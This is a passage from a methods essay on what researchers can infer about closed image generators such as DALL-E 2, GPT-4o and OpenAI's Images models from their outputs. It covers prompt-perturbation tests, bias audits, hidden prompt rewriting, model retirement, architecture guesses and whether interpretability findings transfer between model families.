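The simplest experiment is to change one element of a prompt and compare the pictures. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, built short prompts for DALL-E 2 from 15 relations, such as one thing being on, under or tied to another. The 169 people who judged the pictures said only about 22% matched their prompts.

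"DALL-E 2 mostly failed on these prompts" is a sound behavioural claim. Conwell and Ullman also suggested that such models did not yet grasp even basic relations, which is harder to defend because a generator could represent "under" correctly in its text encoder and still draw the relation wrongly. Toker and colleagues' method of making pictures from the encoder's layers might distinguish this from a failure in the encoder itself, but it needs the weights. The 22% figure is also from 2022 and is weak evidence about current generators.

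Comparisons like this need repetition. OpenAI's football example for the complexity setting in Images 2.6 has only one picture per level. The trophy had a crown at low complexity and a laurel wreath at medium. At high, the "CHAMPIONS" sign moved from in front of the team into the stands. Chance could explain all of this. Suppose a researcher made 40 pictures at each level and found the sign in the stands in 30 of them at high and 12 at low. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two proportions and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of pictures, the difference, with its usual 95% margin, is

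$$p_A - p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

which here comes to 45 percentage points, give or take about 20. The researcher could then say that the setting moves the sign, at least for this prompt.

### Fitting a simple model to the changes

Testing a long prompt word by word is slow, but perturbation-based explanation methods automate the work. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts one such method, SMILE, to language models and to image editors, which alter a picture according to a written instruction. SMILE needs no access to a model's internals.

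In one example the instruction is "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The program makes many variants of it, for instance by leaving words out, and runs each one. For variant $j$ it records which words remain as a list $z_j$ of ones and zeros. It then measures how far the output has moved from the original output, $\Delta_j$, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. Variants close in meaning to the original get a larger weight $w_j$. Finally, the program chooses the numbers $\theta$ that minimise

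$$\sum_j w_j\Big(\Delta_j - \theta_0 - \sum_k \theta_k z_{jk}\Big)^2$$

The size of $\theta_k$ indicates how much word $k$ matters near this prompt, and a heat map over the words can show the results. In the example, variants that kept "snowing" gave snowy scenes and variants without it did not.

Dehghani measured how stable the explanations were on ten prompts with 30 variants each, and how closely the fitted model matched the editor's behaviour. The tests on text included closed models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5. But the image editors, InstructPix2Pix and img2img-turbo, are open, so the image results don't show how well the method works on a closed system that rewrites its prompts.

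The fitted model is simple and can mislead. Suppose a generator imitates the invented painter Orla Venn whenever a prompt contains either of her names. Deleting either name alone changes nothing, but deleting both moves the output by 8 units. A straight-line fit that weights the original prompt and its three edited versions equally assigns 4 units to each name. It accounts for two-thirds of the variation but wrongly predicts a shift of 2 units when only one name is deleted. A heat map would show two moderately important words, but not that either one is enough to trigger the imitation.

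Because pictures vary randomly, each variant needs several of them, which adds to the cost. In one example from OpenAI's price calculator, an Images 2.6 picture costs about 2.5 cents. Sixty variants with 20 pictures each would cost about $30, which is affordable for one prompt but not for thousands. A large coefficient for "snowing" shows only that the word changes what the system returns, not which layer produces the effect or whether it comes from the generator at all.

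### Counting people in pictures

Bias audits measure how often a generator draws people of a given group when the prompt doesn't specify one. Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Representation in 3 Leading Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generators*, collected 2,400 pictures of surgeons in eight specialties from DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Seven reviewers classified the pictures. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew white men more than 98% of the time. Women made up 15.9% of DALL-E 2's surgeons.

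If a third of the pictures came from DALL-E 2, the margin of error on its share of women is about 2.5 points either way, so the sample was large enough. Whether the result shows bias depends on the comparison. In the American data, women made up 14.7% of fully qualified surgeons and 35.8% of surgeons in training. DALL-E 2's share matched the first figure and was well below the second. Generating more pictures can't settle which group pictures of "a surgeon" should resemble.

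The audit also can't show what DALL-E 2's generator would have drawn from the unaltered prompt. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people more diverse when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. Users then asked for a person holding a sign without saying what the sign should read. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", which suggested that OpenAI was adding such words to people's prompts. The pictures gave good evidence of this hidden step only because the added words happened to appear in them.

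Larger audits are easier with open models. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach et al., 2025) used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and made 200 pictures per prompt with each of five generators. Women appeared mostly in caring scenes and men in technical or physical work. At 2.5 cents a picture, the same design would cost about $16,000 for one closed model. A smaller audit can still measure a rate on a few dozen prompts. But 200 pictures of "a nurse" don't measure the rate for "a nurse on a night shift", so it is usually better to spend some of the budget on more wordings.

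### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) made the much bolder claim, based on outputs, that the gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures was not random and that the model seemed to have developed a vocabulary of its own. They asked DALL-E 2 for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The picture contained gibberish, as DALL-E 2's pictures usually did when they included text. When they used some of it as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that had disturbed their crops. They also reported that another phrase meant bugs or pests only "sometimes".

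Benjamin Hilton, a researcher, soon replied on Twitter with his own trials. When he added "3D render" to the phrase for bugs, he got sea creatures as well, and he thought chance was the most likely explanation. Others pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. DALL-E 2's text encoder splits an unfamiliar string into short pieces, so pieces shared with real bird names could make birds more likely to appear in the picture.

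In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Raphaël Millière supported this kind of explanation by building nonsense words from parts of real ones. "Uccoisegeljaros", assembled from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds", made DALL-E 2 draw birds. Word pieces can therefore be enough to make some made-up words work without any private vocabulary, but this doesn't show that they explain "Vicootes".

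Researchers agree that DALL-E 2 drew birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" but disagree about why. A better experiment could have narrowed the disagreement using outputs alone. Daras and Dimakis's claim implies that gibberish from a picture about vegetables should produce pictures of vegetables more often than gibberish from a picture about trains does. A researcher could copy 100 strings from pictures on 20 subjects, generate new pictures from each string, and ask judges who don't know the source to guess the original subject. If the judges guessed no better than chance, the strings would not carry the subjects of their pictures. If they guessed well, the strings might still work only because they contain pieces of real words, and distinguishing that from a learned vocabulary would require the text encoder's vectors. Neither experiment is now possible through OpenAI's API, because it no longer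 offers DALL-E 2.

### Text the researcher didn't write

The test would have been harder still with DALL-E 3. Its API used a language model to rewrite every prompt, for safety and to add detail. Users could not turn this off, though OpenAI suggested wording that asked for fewer changes. The rewriting might have turned a nonsense phrase into a sensible sentence before it reached the generator. The API returned the revised prompt, so researchers could at least see what had changed.

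OpenAI's current APIs differ in whether they return the revised prompt. The Responses API, where a chat model revises the prompt, does. OpenAI's example starts from a request for a cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. Someone studying where the image model places the scarf, or why its animals look cute, would be studying the chat model's revisions.

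A researcher who can see the rewrites can separate some of the causes. Suppose 70 of 100 rewrites of "a nurse at work" specify a woman. Comparing the pictures from those 70 with the pictures from the other 30 would show how much of the imbalance was already in the text. The researcher could also send the neutral rewrites to the Image API, which takes a prompt directly.

According to OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for the Image API, GPT image models don't return a revised prompt. The prompt may not be revised at all, or the API may not return the revised version. The page also says that SVG output doesn't support `prompt_rewriter`, which it never describes. The name suggests a rewriting step that some requests can use, though it may be left over from an internal version. OpenAI says it sends the model additional instructions when a mask restricts an edit to one region, but it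 doesn't publish them.

Researchers can establish even less when a generator plans its pictures, as Images 2.0 does in thinking mode. OpenAI tested the model on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the pictures from the ordinary mode broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the gap to the thinking mode's safety training. Outsiders see only the pictures that aren't blocked, so they could not have measured this gap or traced it to that training.

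Planning is on by default in Images 2.6. According to OpenAI's guide, both models use high complexity when a request omits the setting. The lowest level is "low", so there is no documented way to switch planning off. Images 2.6 also doesn't support the setting that returns a summary of a model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's prompting guide. The response does include the number of text tokens and image tokens the model generated. If the number of text tokens rose with complexity, that would be some evidence of the plan's length. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the count includes planning, and researchers couldn't infer the plan's content from its length.

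Hidden text can also mislead a perturbation test. An experimenter who deletes "snowing" may find snow anyway because another model put the word back.

### Why a result may not repeat

Lee and colleagues could change one phrase and keep the same starting noise. But the *Create image* reference for OpenAI's API lists no setting for a random seed, so researchers using the API can't reproduce an individual picture, though they can reproduce a rate measured across many pictures.

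The rate may also change over time. OpenAI offers dated versions of its 2.0 and 2.5 image models, such as `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`, which let researchers name the version they used. In November 2026 the reference listed no dated version of either 2.6 model. Without one, a researcher who gets different rates in two different months can't easily tell whether OpenAI has updated the model. Even with a dated version, the surrounding checks may change, and OpenAI writes that it has continuously improved its safety classifier and policies. As a precaution, researchers can send the same prompts every week and record the results, which would reveal a sizeable change but not its cause.

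Retirement ends the possibility of repeating anything. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and the schedule OpenAI published in November 2026.

| Model | Notice given | Removal from the API |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | 14 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| gpt-image-1 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini | 2 June 2026 | Planned for 1 December 2026 |
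| gpt-image-2 | 10 November 2026 | Planned for 10 February 2027 |

The last two rows are plans, and the schedule does not confirm that the December removals took place. Under the schedule, gpt-image-2, released in April 2026, should last less than ten months. Even developers who follow OpenAI's advice have to keep switching models. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* recommended gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini to developers who were about to lose DALL-E. Three weeks after DALL-E's shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would remove those two as well.

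OpenAI also now promises less notice before it shuts down an image model. In August 2026 it promised at least six months for generally available models and had no separate rule for image models. By November it had set a minimum of three months for image models. Peer review often takes longer than that, so when a reviewer asks for another experiment, the researcher may no longer be able to run it. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but it directs them to its sales team.

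By contrast, anyone who kept the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 can still run it, and can reuse the original seeds if the first team recorded them.

### Where output studies are strong

A single picture can show that a system is able to produce something, such as a forbidden symbol, whatever the mechanism. The researcher needs to keep the prompt, settings, date and unedited file so that others can check the claim. Establishing a pattern takes more evidence, as the hidden-vocabulary dispute shows. One picture of birds shows that a phrase can produce birds, but to claim that the phrase means "birds", a researcher needs to measure how often it produces them and compare that with other phrases.

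An API is most useful for measuring how often stated prompts produce a given kind of picture. Researchers should report the model version and the access route with the result, because the same prompt may pass through a chat model on one route but not on another. Sampling error is easy to calculate. It is harder to ensure that judges label the pictures consistently and that the prompts resemble what people ask for, and access to the weights would solve neither problem.

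Comparisons between versions work the same way. Suppose a researcher generates 500 pictures of "a nurse" with each version, and 60% of those from gpt-image-2 show women, compared with 52% of those from the 2.6 version of Flare. The difference is 8 percentage points, give or take about 6, so the change is probably real. With 100 pictures from each, the margin would be about 14 points and the comparison would be inconclusive. The larger study would still not show whether the new weights, the planning or some unseen rewriting caused the change, but someone choosing between the two versions wouldn't need to know that.

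OpenAI advises customers to save a set of prompts and outputs before they change models, and to use the saved pictures if the old model has shut down. Researchers can do the same, but only for prompts that someone ran before the shutdown. On OpenAI's schedule, researchers have until 10 February 2027 to save outputs from gpt-image-2.

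## Inferring the design of GPT-4o image generation from its pictures

In April 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, Yan, Ye and colleagues tried to work out its design from its pictures. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), they concluded that it probably uses an autoregressive model to plan each picture and a diffusion model to produce the pixels. They may well be right, but their experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than they claimed.

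### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has made one plain statement about the design, in the PDF of its March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card. It contrasted DALL-E, a diffusion model, with 4o image generation, "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". The web page that introduces the addendum omits that sentence. The statement rules out a pure diffusion model like DALL-E 3, but it leaves open what turns the autoregressive model's output into pixels. A hybrid such as BLIP3-o uses a diffusion decoder for this step, and OpenAI could fairly call such a system autoregressive.

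The other clue is the generated photograph that opens OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), which shows a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. The notes on the board are about modelling text, pixels and sound with one large autoregressive transformer. They list two drawbacks, and one of the proposed fixes is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". A diagram in the corner shows four stages: tokens, transformer, diffusion, pixels.

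Yan and colleagues called the diagram on the board an "easter egg" and counted it as evidence. The published prompt dictated every word on the board, so the words did not come from the model. But someone at OpenAI chose them to advertise the product and probably knew how it worked. The diagram is a good hint, although the notes begin with "Suppose" and OpenAI has not committed itself to the diagram's accuracy.

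### A classifier with two possible answers

Yan and colleagues considered two designs. In the first, called next-scale prediction or VAR, an autoregressive model generates a small, coarse version of the picture and then adds detail at larger and larger sizes. They considered it partly because ChatGPT's interface showed pictures sharpening as they appeared, which is weak evidence because OpenAI decides what users see while they wait. The second design was the hybrid, with a diffusion model as the decoder.

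To choose between the two designs, the researchers generated 10,000 pictures with a next-scale generator and 10,000 with a diffusion decoder, using the same prompts for both. The prompts came from GenEval, a benchmark of short requests such as "a photo of a blue TV". They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart and ran it on pictures from GPT-4o. OpenAI had no API for the new generator yet, so the team wrote scripts that typed prompts into ChatGPT's web page and opened a new window for each one.

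The classifier "consistently" labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion, and Yan and colleagues called this strong empirical evidence. They gave no percentage for "consistently" and no error rate for the classifier. Because the classifier was not trained on GPT-4o's pictures, the relevant error rate is the one on unfamiliar generators, not the one on new pictures from the two generators it was trained on.

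Using the same prompts was sensible because it stopped the classifier from relying on subject matter. But two generators can also differ in training data, sharpness, colour and resolution, and a classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of pictures most easily. If the diffusion pictures were sharper, it could have learned to detect sharpness.

Researchers could easily check the classifier by running it on pictures from Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model with no diffusion decoder. If the classifier labelled those pictures as diffusion too, its result for GPT-4o would be very weak evidence about that model's design. A stronger experiment would train the classifier on several generators of each kind and test it on others.

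### Processing after the decoder

Yan and colleagues themselves suspected that GPT-4o alters its pictures after the decoder produces them. When they gave it a blurry picture and asked for it back unchanged, it returned a sharp one. They took this as a sign of a built-in super-resolution step, which enlarges a picture and adds fine detail.

If they were right, the classifier may have been examining the upscaler's output. Some upscalers, including those in Google's Imagen, are diffusion models. The classifier could therefore also label an autoregressive generator "diffusion" because of its upscaler, even if its decoder did not use diffusion.

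Their other evidence for upscaling comes from testing whether existing detectors of AI-generated pictures could recognise GPT-4o's output. One detector, NPR, looks for traces that enlarging a picture leaves in neighbouring pixels. The paper's text gives NPR's accuracy as 99% and cites this as support for the upscaling theory, but the table of results gives 78.25%. If the table is right, NPR did about as well as a general-purpose detector based on CLIP (77.81%) and worse than DRCT (88.24%), a detector built for diffusion pictures, which would make the evidence for upscaling much weaker.

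Both numbers could be correct if the 99% covers only GPT-4o's pictures and the 78.25% also covers the real photographs in the test. Suppose the test had equal numbers of each. NPR would then have classified only 57.5% of the real photographs correctly. We could learn little about GPT-4o's pictures from a detector that also labels more than four in ten real photographs as fake. The paper doesn't say whether this is the explanation.

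### A design missing from the list

A classifier with two labels always outputs one of them, even when neither is right. At least one other design for GPT-4o was plausible in 2025, a plain autoregressive one like Janus-Pro's. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* pointed to two earlier models of this kind, LlamaGen and Google's Parti, while stressing that its analysis rested on assumptions and observations.

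A small calculation shows how much the missing option matters. Let $E$ be the event that the classifier labels GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion. Suppose that this would happen with probability 0.95 if GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder ($D$) and 0.05 if it uses next-scale prediction ($V$). If those are the only two possibilities and they start out equally likely, then

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.95$$

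Now let $O$ stand for any other design, and give $D$, $V$ and $O$ starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Nobody has measured how the classifier treats other designs. Suppose it labels them as diffusion with probability 0.8, perhaps because of an upscaler. Then

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.68$$

The diffusion decoder is still the most likely design, but confidence in it has fallen from 95% to 68%. The result that seemed to confirm diffusion has also raised the probability of an unlisted design from 20% to about 29%.

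More pictures from GPT-4o would barely help. They all come from the same system, so if an upscaler causes the classifier to err on the first picture, it will probably cause the same error on the next thousand. Researchers need to test the classifier on more generators whose designs are known.

### The stages before the decoder

Even a perfect test for diffusion decoders would leave most of the design unknown. Yan and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4o's image tokens are discrete codebook entries, as in Janus-Pro, or continuous vectors. They favoured continuous vectors partly because GPT-4o could not return a picture unchanged and often altered the lighting, colours and faces, whereas they considered discrete tokenizers (the networks that convert pictures to tokens and back) good at reproducing pictures accurately. They also cited work suggesting that discrete tokens can impair a model's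 understanding of pictures.

In *VTBench*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested the premise of the first argument. They passed pictures through the tokenizers of many open models and compared the reconstructions with the originals. They could not access GPT-4o's tokenizer, so they asked the whole system to recreate each picture exactly. The table shows some of their results for 100 film posters. The first measure, PSNR, compares pixels, and a higher value means a closer match. The second is the rate of errors in the lettering, as read by Qwen2.5-VL, one of three text-reading models they tried.

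| System | Image representation | Pixel match (PSNR, dB) | Errors in lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Continuous | 44.4 | 0.04% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Continuous | 38.9 | 0.04% |
| Infinity (larger version) | Discrete, next-scale | 39.3 | 0.4% |
| VAR (512-pixel version) | Discrete, next-scale | 26.5 | 12.6% |
| Janus-Pro | Discrete | 25.3 | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 17.8 | 1.9% |

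Across the whole benchmark, the continuous representations reconstructed pictures better than the discrete ones, the opposite of what Yan and colleagues assumed. Some of the gap in this table exists because VAR and Janus-Pro processed smaller versions of the posters.

GPT-4o matched the pixels worse than any other system in the table but got nearly all the lettering right. A tokenizer that lost that much detail would normally garble small letters too. More likely, GPT-4o identifies what the poster contains and redraws it, which it could do with either kind of token. Its failure to copy a picture is therefore poor evidence for continuous tokens.

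The second argument is a guess about what a sensible developer would choose. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by using one representation for reading pictures and another for drawing them, as DeepSeek did in Janus-Pro.

Yan and colleagues ended with four candidate designs. All have a diffusion decoder but differ in the visual encoder, the part that processes pictures the user supplies. The team ran no test that could distinguish among the four.

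### Rival accounts of the same behaviour

Lin and colleagues drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. They gave GPT-4o pictures of text too blurred for people to read and asked for exact copies. Three other image editors left the text illegible, but GPT-4o returned clean, sensible sentences. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to read the blurred originals, its answers closely matched those sentences.

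Yan and colleagues had attributed the sharpening of blurry pictures to an upscaler, while Lin and colleagues attributed it to a language model filling in likely content. Lin and colleagues' explanation is better for text, because nothing would lead an upscaler working alone to produce the same sentences as the chat model. They argued that a single autoregressive model both reads and draws pictures, using a tokenizer that preserves a great deal of detail.

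The experiment doesn't establish that much. A chat model could read the blurred page, write down its guess, and pass the sentences to a separate generator. A hybrid that placed a language model before a diffusion decoder could also restore the text. Lin and colleagues allowed for a diffusion-based decoder, but they thought a next-scale tokenizer more likely because it suits the way language models take in and produce tokens. Yan and colleagues had rejected that design based on their classifier's results.

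The same difficulty affects GPT-4o's results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world. A typical prompt asks for an octopus's behaviour when in danger, and a good picture shows it releasing ink. GPT-4o scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for FLUX.1 and 0.35 for the larger Janus-Pro model. Yan and colleagues attributed GPT-4o's score to its ability to use knowledge while generating images. But their prompts went through ChatGPT, where the chat model could have added the ink to the request before the image generator received it.

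Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) give a third account in *BLIP3o-NEXT*. They state in passing, without a source, that GPT-4o produces discrete image tokens that a diffusion model then refines. Their own open model works similarly. Its autoregressive part predicts 729 discrete tokens for each picture, and the internal vectors behind those tokens guide a diffusion model. In the earlier BLIP3-o, the autoregressive part produced continuous vectors instead. The two models differ on the point in dispute about GPT-4o, but both end in a diffusion model, so a classifier that recognised every diffusion decoder correctly would give them the same label.

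Researchers also can't tell such designs apart by picture quality, because Chen and colleagues found that most ways of combining an autoregressive model with a diffusion model perform about equally well. The newsletter Interconnects offered another combination as the best guess, in which the autoregressive model drafts the picture patch by patch and a diffusion model starts from that draft instead of random noise.

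| Account | Output of the autoregressive part | What produces the pixels | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Continuous tokens | Diffusion decoder | Classifier, failed copies, OpenAI's whiteboard |
| Lin and colleagues | Probably discrete tokens at increasing scales | Probably the tokenizer's own decoder | Restored text, precise edits, fit with language models |
| Chen and colleagues | Discrete tokens | Diffusion model | None given |
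| Interconnects | A draft of the picture | Diffusion model starting from the draft | Informed guess |

All four accounts include an autoregressive model, which OpenAI had already disclosed. Three also include diffusion, which the whiteboard suggests. I put more weight on the whiteboard than on the classifier, because whoever wrote its text probably had inside knowledge. The published evidence does not firmly establish whether the tokens are discrete or continuous, so a researcher hoping to apply findings from an open model would not know which open model to choose.

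### Later models

OpenAI's newer system cards don't resolve the question. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has a section on data and training but does not cover the architecture. OpenAI may have kept GPT-4o's design, changed the decoder or replaced the whole system.

In one test in that card, OpenAI gave the newer image models biology and cybersecurity questions that it normally uses to test language models. It told them to draw a picture containing their working and a final answer, then graded the answer in the picture. Outsiders could try this with harmless questions, and a high score would show that the system can reason its way to an answer and draw it. They would still have to rule out that a chat model had solved the problem first and supplied the text.

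Anyone who repeats the classifier experiment on Images 2.5 must account for its SynthID watermark, which pictures from open models normally lack. A better experiment on the original generator would need old pictures, because OpenAI has scheduled its API version, gpt-image-1, for removal. Yan and colleagues published their code and evaluation datasets, which another team could use as a starting point.

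## Whether findings on open diffusion models carry over to closed autoregressive generators

Nearly all published experiments on the internals of open image generators used diffusion models, whereas OpenAI has described GPT-4o image generation as autoregressive. Someone who applies Basu and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion to ChatGPT Images therefore assumes both that they hold for another family of models and that they hold for a model nobody outside OpenAI can examine. Researchers can test the first assumption on open models, but they can test the second only indirectly.

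### What "carry over" can mean

A finding can carry over in three senses. The other model may contain the same component, the component may do the same job there, and the same intervention may have the same effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Van Gogh's style disappears when two cross-attention layers receive a prompt that doesn't name him. To extend this finding to another generator, a researcher has to ask whether it has cross-attention layers, whether a painter's style enters the picture through them, and whether changing the prompt in two of them would remove the style.

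A claim about a component doesn't apply to a generator that lacks it. A generator without cross-attention, for example, must still use some other mechanism to turn the words "Van Gogh" into a swirling sky. A component that does the same job in another model can also respond differently to an intervention, as Basu and colleagues found when they tried their edits on DeepFloyd.

### The two families part by part

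The table compares Stable Diffusion with a plain autoregressive generator such as Janus-Pro.

| Stable Diffusion | Plain autoregressive generator | What happens to findings about it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text encoder | Usually none; the prompt passes through the same layers as the picture | A claim about an encoder layer loses its meaning |
| Cross-attention from picture to prompt | Attention within one sequence of prompt and image tokens | Attention maps have a counterpart, but it may not show the same thing |
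| Denoising steps, each revising the whole grid | Token positions, each filled once | "Layout comes first" can be tested again; "at step 10" has no translation |
| Grid of continuous numbers | Entries from a codebook | Small shifts to the grid have no counterpart; shifts to activations do |

The term "autoregressive" also covers several designs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes open models that generate and interpret images in different ways. Chameleon uses one set of tokens for text and images, Janus-Pro has separate visual encoders for the two tasks, and Show-o predicts text word by word but fills in hidden image tokens. LlamaGen, another open autoregressive generator, has a separate text encoder, a version of the T5 network that DeepFloyd uses.

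Some claims about diffusion models don't hold for all of them. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) says that concepts such as style can be localised in a diffusion model's text encoder, but Basu and colleagues' later work showed that this isn't true of SDXL or DeepFloyd. For Janus-Pro, the nearest equivalent would be a claim about the activations at the prompt's token positions, and researchers would have to establish it from scratch.

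### Attention within one sequence

Some editing methods for diffusion models preserve an image's layout when the prompt changes by copying attention maps from the original run into the new one. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor Token Matching*, tried this with LlamaGen, an autoregressive model. The layout survived, but textures blurred, objects had the wrong proportions and the lighting was inconsistent. The maps of attention from image tokens to the prompt contained very little spatial information, although attention among the image tokens did reflect the layout.

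LlamaGen has a counterpart to cross-attention, but its map for the word "bicycle" would probably not outline the bicycle as Tang and colleagues' maps did in Stable Diffusion. Hu and colleagues preserved the layout differently, by drawing several candidate tokens at each position of the new picture and normally keeping the one closest to the original picture's token.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Unified VLMs*, reported a more encouraging result for Janus, the autoregressive predecessor of Janus-Pro. Some of its attention heads concentrated on the part of the picture that matched a word in the prompt, while others spread their attention widely. This doesn't contradict the LlamaGen result, because Luo and colleagues showed only selected heads from a different model. Selecting heads in LlamaGen the same way would show whether it also has useful attention maps.

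### Specialised heads

Luo and colleagues also compared Janus with Muddit, a masked-diffusion model, which starts with every image token hidden and fills the tokens in over repeated steps. Both models use guidance, with a substitute for the prompt in the second run. For each attention head, the researchers measured

$$\delta = \lVert h_{\text{prompt}} - h_{\text{substitute}} \rVert$$

where the two vectors are the head's activations in the two runs. A head with a large $\delta$ responds strongly to the prompt.

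The ranking of heads by $\delta$ hardly changed across 500 prompts. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.970 in Janus and 0.975 in Muddit, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then weakened the response of the least sensitive heads. On animal pictures, this improved Muddit's FID, a measure of picture quality on which lower is better, from 37.4 to 30.4 at the same guidance scale. Weakening randomly chosen heads worsened it to 39.3. In Janus, weakening the least sensitive heads improved FID slightly, from 27.3 to 26.0, and weakening random heads gave 27.1.

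In both models, therefore, some heads respond to the prompt much more than others, but the location of those heads differs. The heads that Luo and colleagues weakened were mostly in the later layers of Muddit but in the early layers of Janus. The experiments also differed, since the researchers measured different activations in the two models and intervened at every step in Muddit but only while Janus was processing the prompt. When the models described pictures instead of drawing them, Muddit's ranking became unstable, and the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.67 over the run.

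Part of the stability may arise because a head with large activations tends to have a large $\delta$ for every prompt, whatever its role. Muddit also predicts discrete tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about models like Stable Diffusion that work on continuous numbers.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) found specialised heads in models that produce text. They compared each head's output in the language model Mistral-7B with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word, and found heads associated with months, nationalities and numbers. Reversing the sign of 32 heads associated with toxic words roughly halved the number of toxic replies on one test set, while reversing 32 random heads made almost no difference.

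This is indirect evidence about autoregressive image generators, which are often built on the same kind of network. But the method gets its readable labels from a vocabulary of words, whereas Janus-Pro generates images from codebook entries that have no names. A researcher could make the same measurement on Janus-Pro but would have to work out what the entries depict before the results meant much.

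### When a picture's layout is settled

Janus-Pro fills its 24 by 24 grid of image tokens row by row from the top. Huang (2026), in *LOCUS*, cites studies of diffusion models in which the early denoising steps fixed composition, while style and texture could still change later. Huang looked for a similar order among image tokens.

Huang used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". The program generates both pictures, saves the activations from one run and copies them into the other over a chosen stretch $W$ of the token sequence. For an attribute $a$, such as colour, the score is

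$$C_a(W) = \frac{\text{pairs in which } a \text{ switches to the other prompt's value}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

The next table shows how much of the sequence, counting from the start, Huang had to copy before half the pairs switched.

| Attribute | Janus-Pro | LlamaGen-XL | Lumina-mGPT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 8% | 31% | Not tested |
| Position | 15% | 6% | 33% |
| Size | 28% | 19% | Not tested |
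| Colour | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Material | 40% | 50% | Not tested |

All three models settled position before colour, but only Janus-Pro settled the number of objects early. The samples were small. The Janus-Pro figure for position comes from three pairs, and its figure for the number of objects comes from eight, with an uncertainty interval from 4% to 61% of the sequence.

The time at which the model draws an object can't fully explain why its colour settles later. To test this, Huang placed objects at the top, centre and bottom of the picture and copied activations four rows at a time. Copying the bottom eight rows never changed an object's colour, even for objects near the bottom.

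Hu and colleagues found something similar in LlamaGen. Disturbing the first fifth of the tokens changed a standard measure of structural similarity by 0.56, compared with 0.08 for the last fifth. The model's design guarantees part of this gap, because changing the last fifth can't affect tokens the model has already chosen.

Huang also trained a sparse autoencoder on Janus-Pro and found 148 features that each responded to a single colour. A simple classifier identified an object's colour from the activations 67% of the time, from ten options. But adding the direction for a different colour at the start of the sequence overrode the colour in the prompt in only 26.7% of trials, about as often as adding a random direction did. Adding the colour direction along the whole sequence worked nearly every time. Tools developed on diffusion models can therefore work on an autoregressive model, but a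 steering experiment can fail because the researcher chose the wrong part of the sequence.

Huang found that copying activations over the whole sequence switched the colour at all six layers tested, and concluded that the choice of layer hardly matters for colour. Basu and colleagues found large differences between layers in Stable Diffusion, but they restored only one layer's output at a time, so the two results don't conflict. Huang replaced the running total to which every layer adds its output, so all later layers worked from the other picture's values. Replacing that total over a whole sequence is likely to work at almost any layer, whichever layers normally handle colour.

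In a practical test, Huang adjusted the part of the sequence that corresponded to the error in each picture. Accuracy on a set of difficult prompts rose from 24.6% to 46.8%. Always adjusting the first few tokens instead raised it to 43.6%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing when each attribute settles.

### One edit in four models

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, came closest to testing the same intervention across families. They tried to make models draw an unfamiliar object without changing any weights. They gave the model pictures of the object and recorded $a$, the average internal vector at one layer. They also gave the object a made-up name and recorded the name's vector $h$ at the same layer. They then replaced $h$ with

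$$h' = \bar h + \lVert h - \bar h \rVert \, \frac{a - \bar a}{\lVert a - \bar a \rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar a$ are averages over all the new names and all the new objects. This keeps what the names have in common but makes each name differ from the others in the same direction as its object's pictures do. Finally, they asked for "a photo of a" followed by the made-up name.

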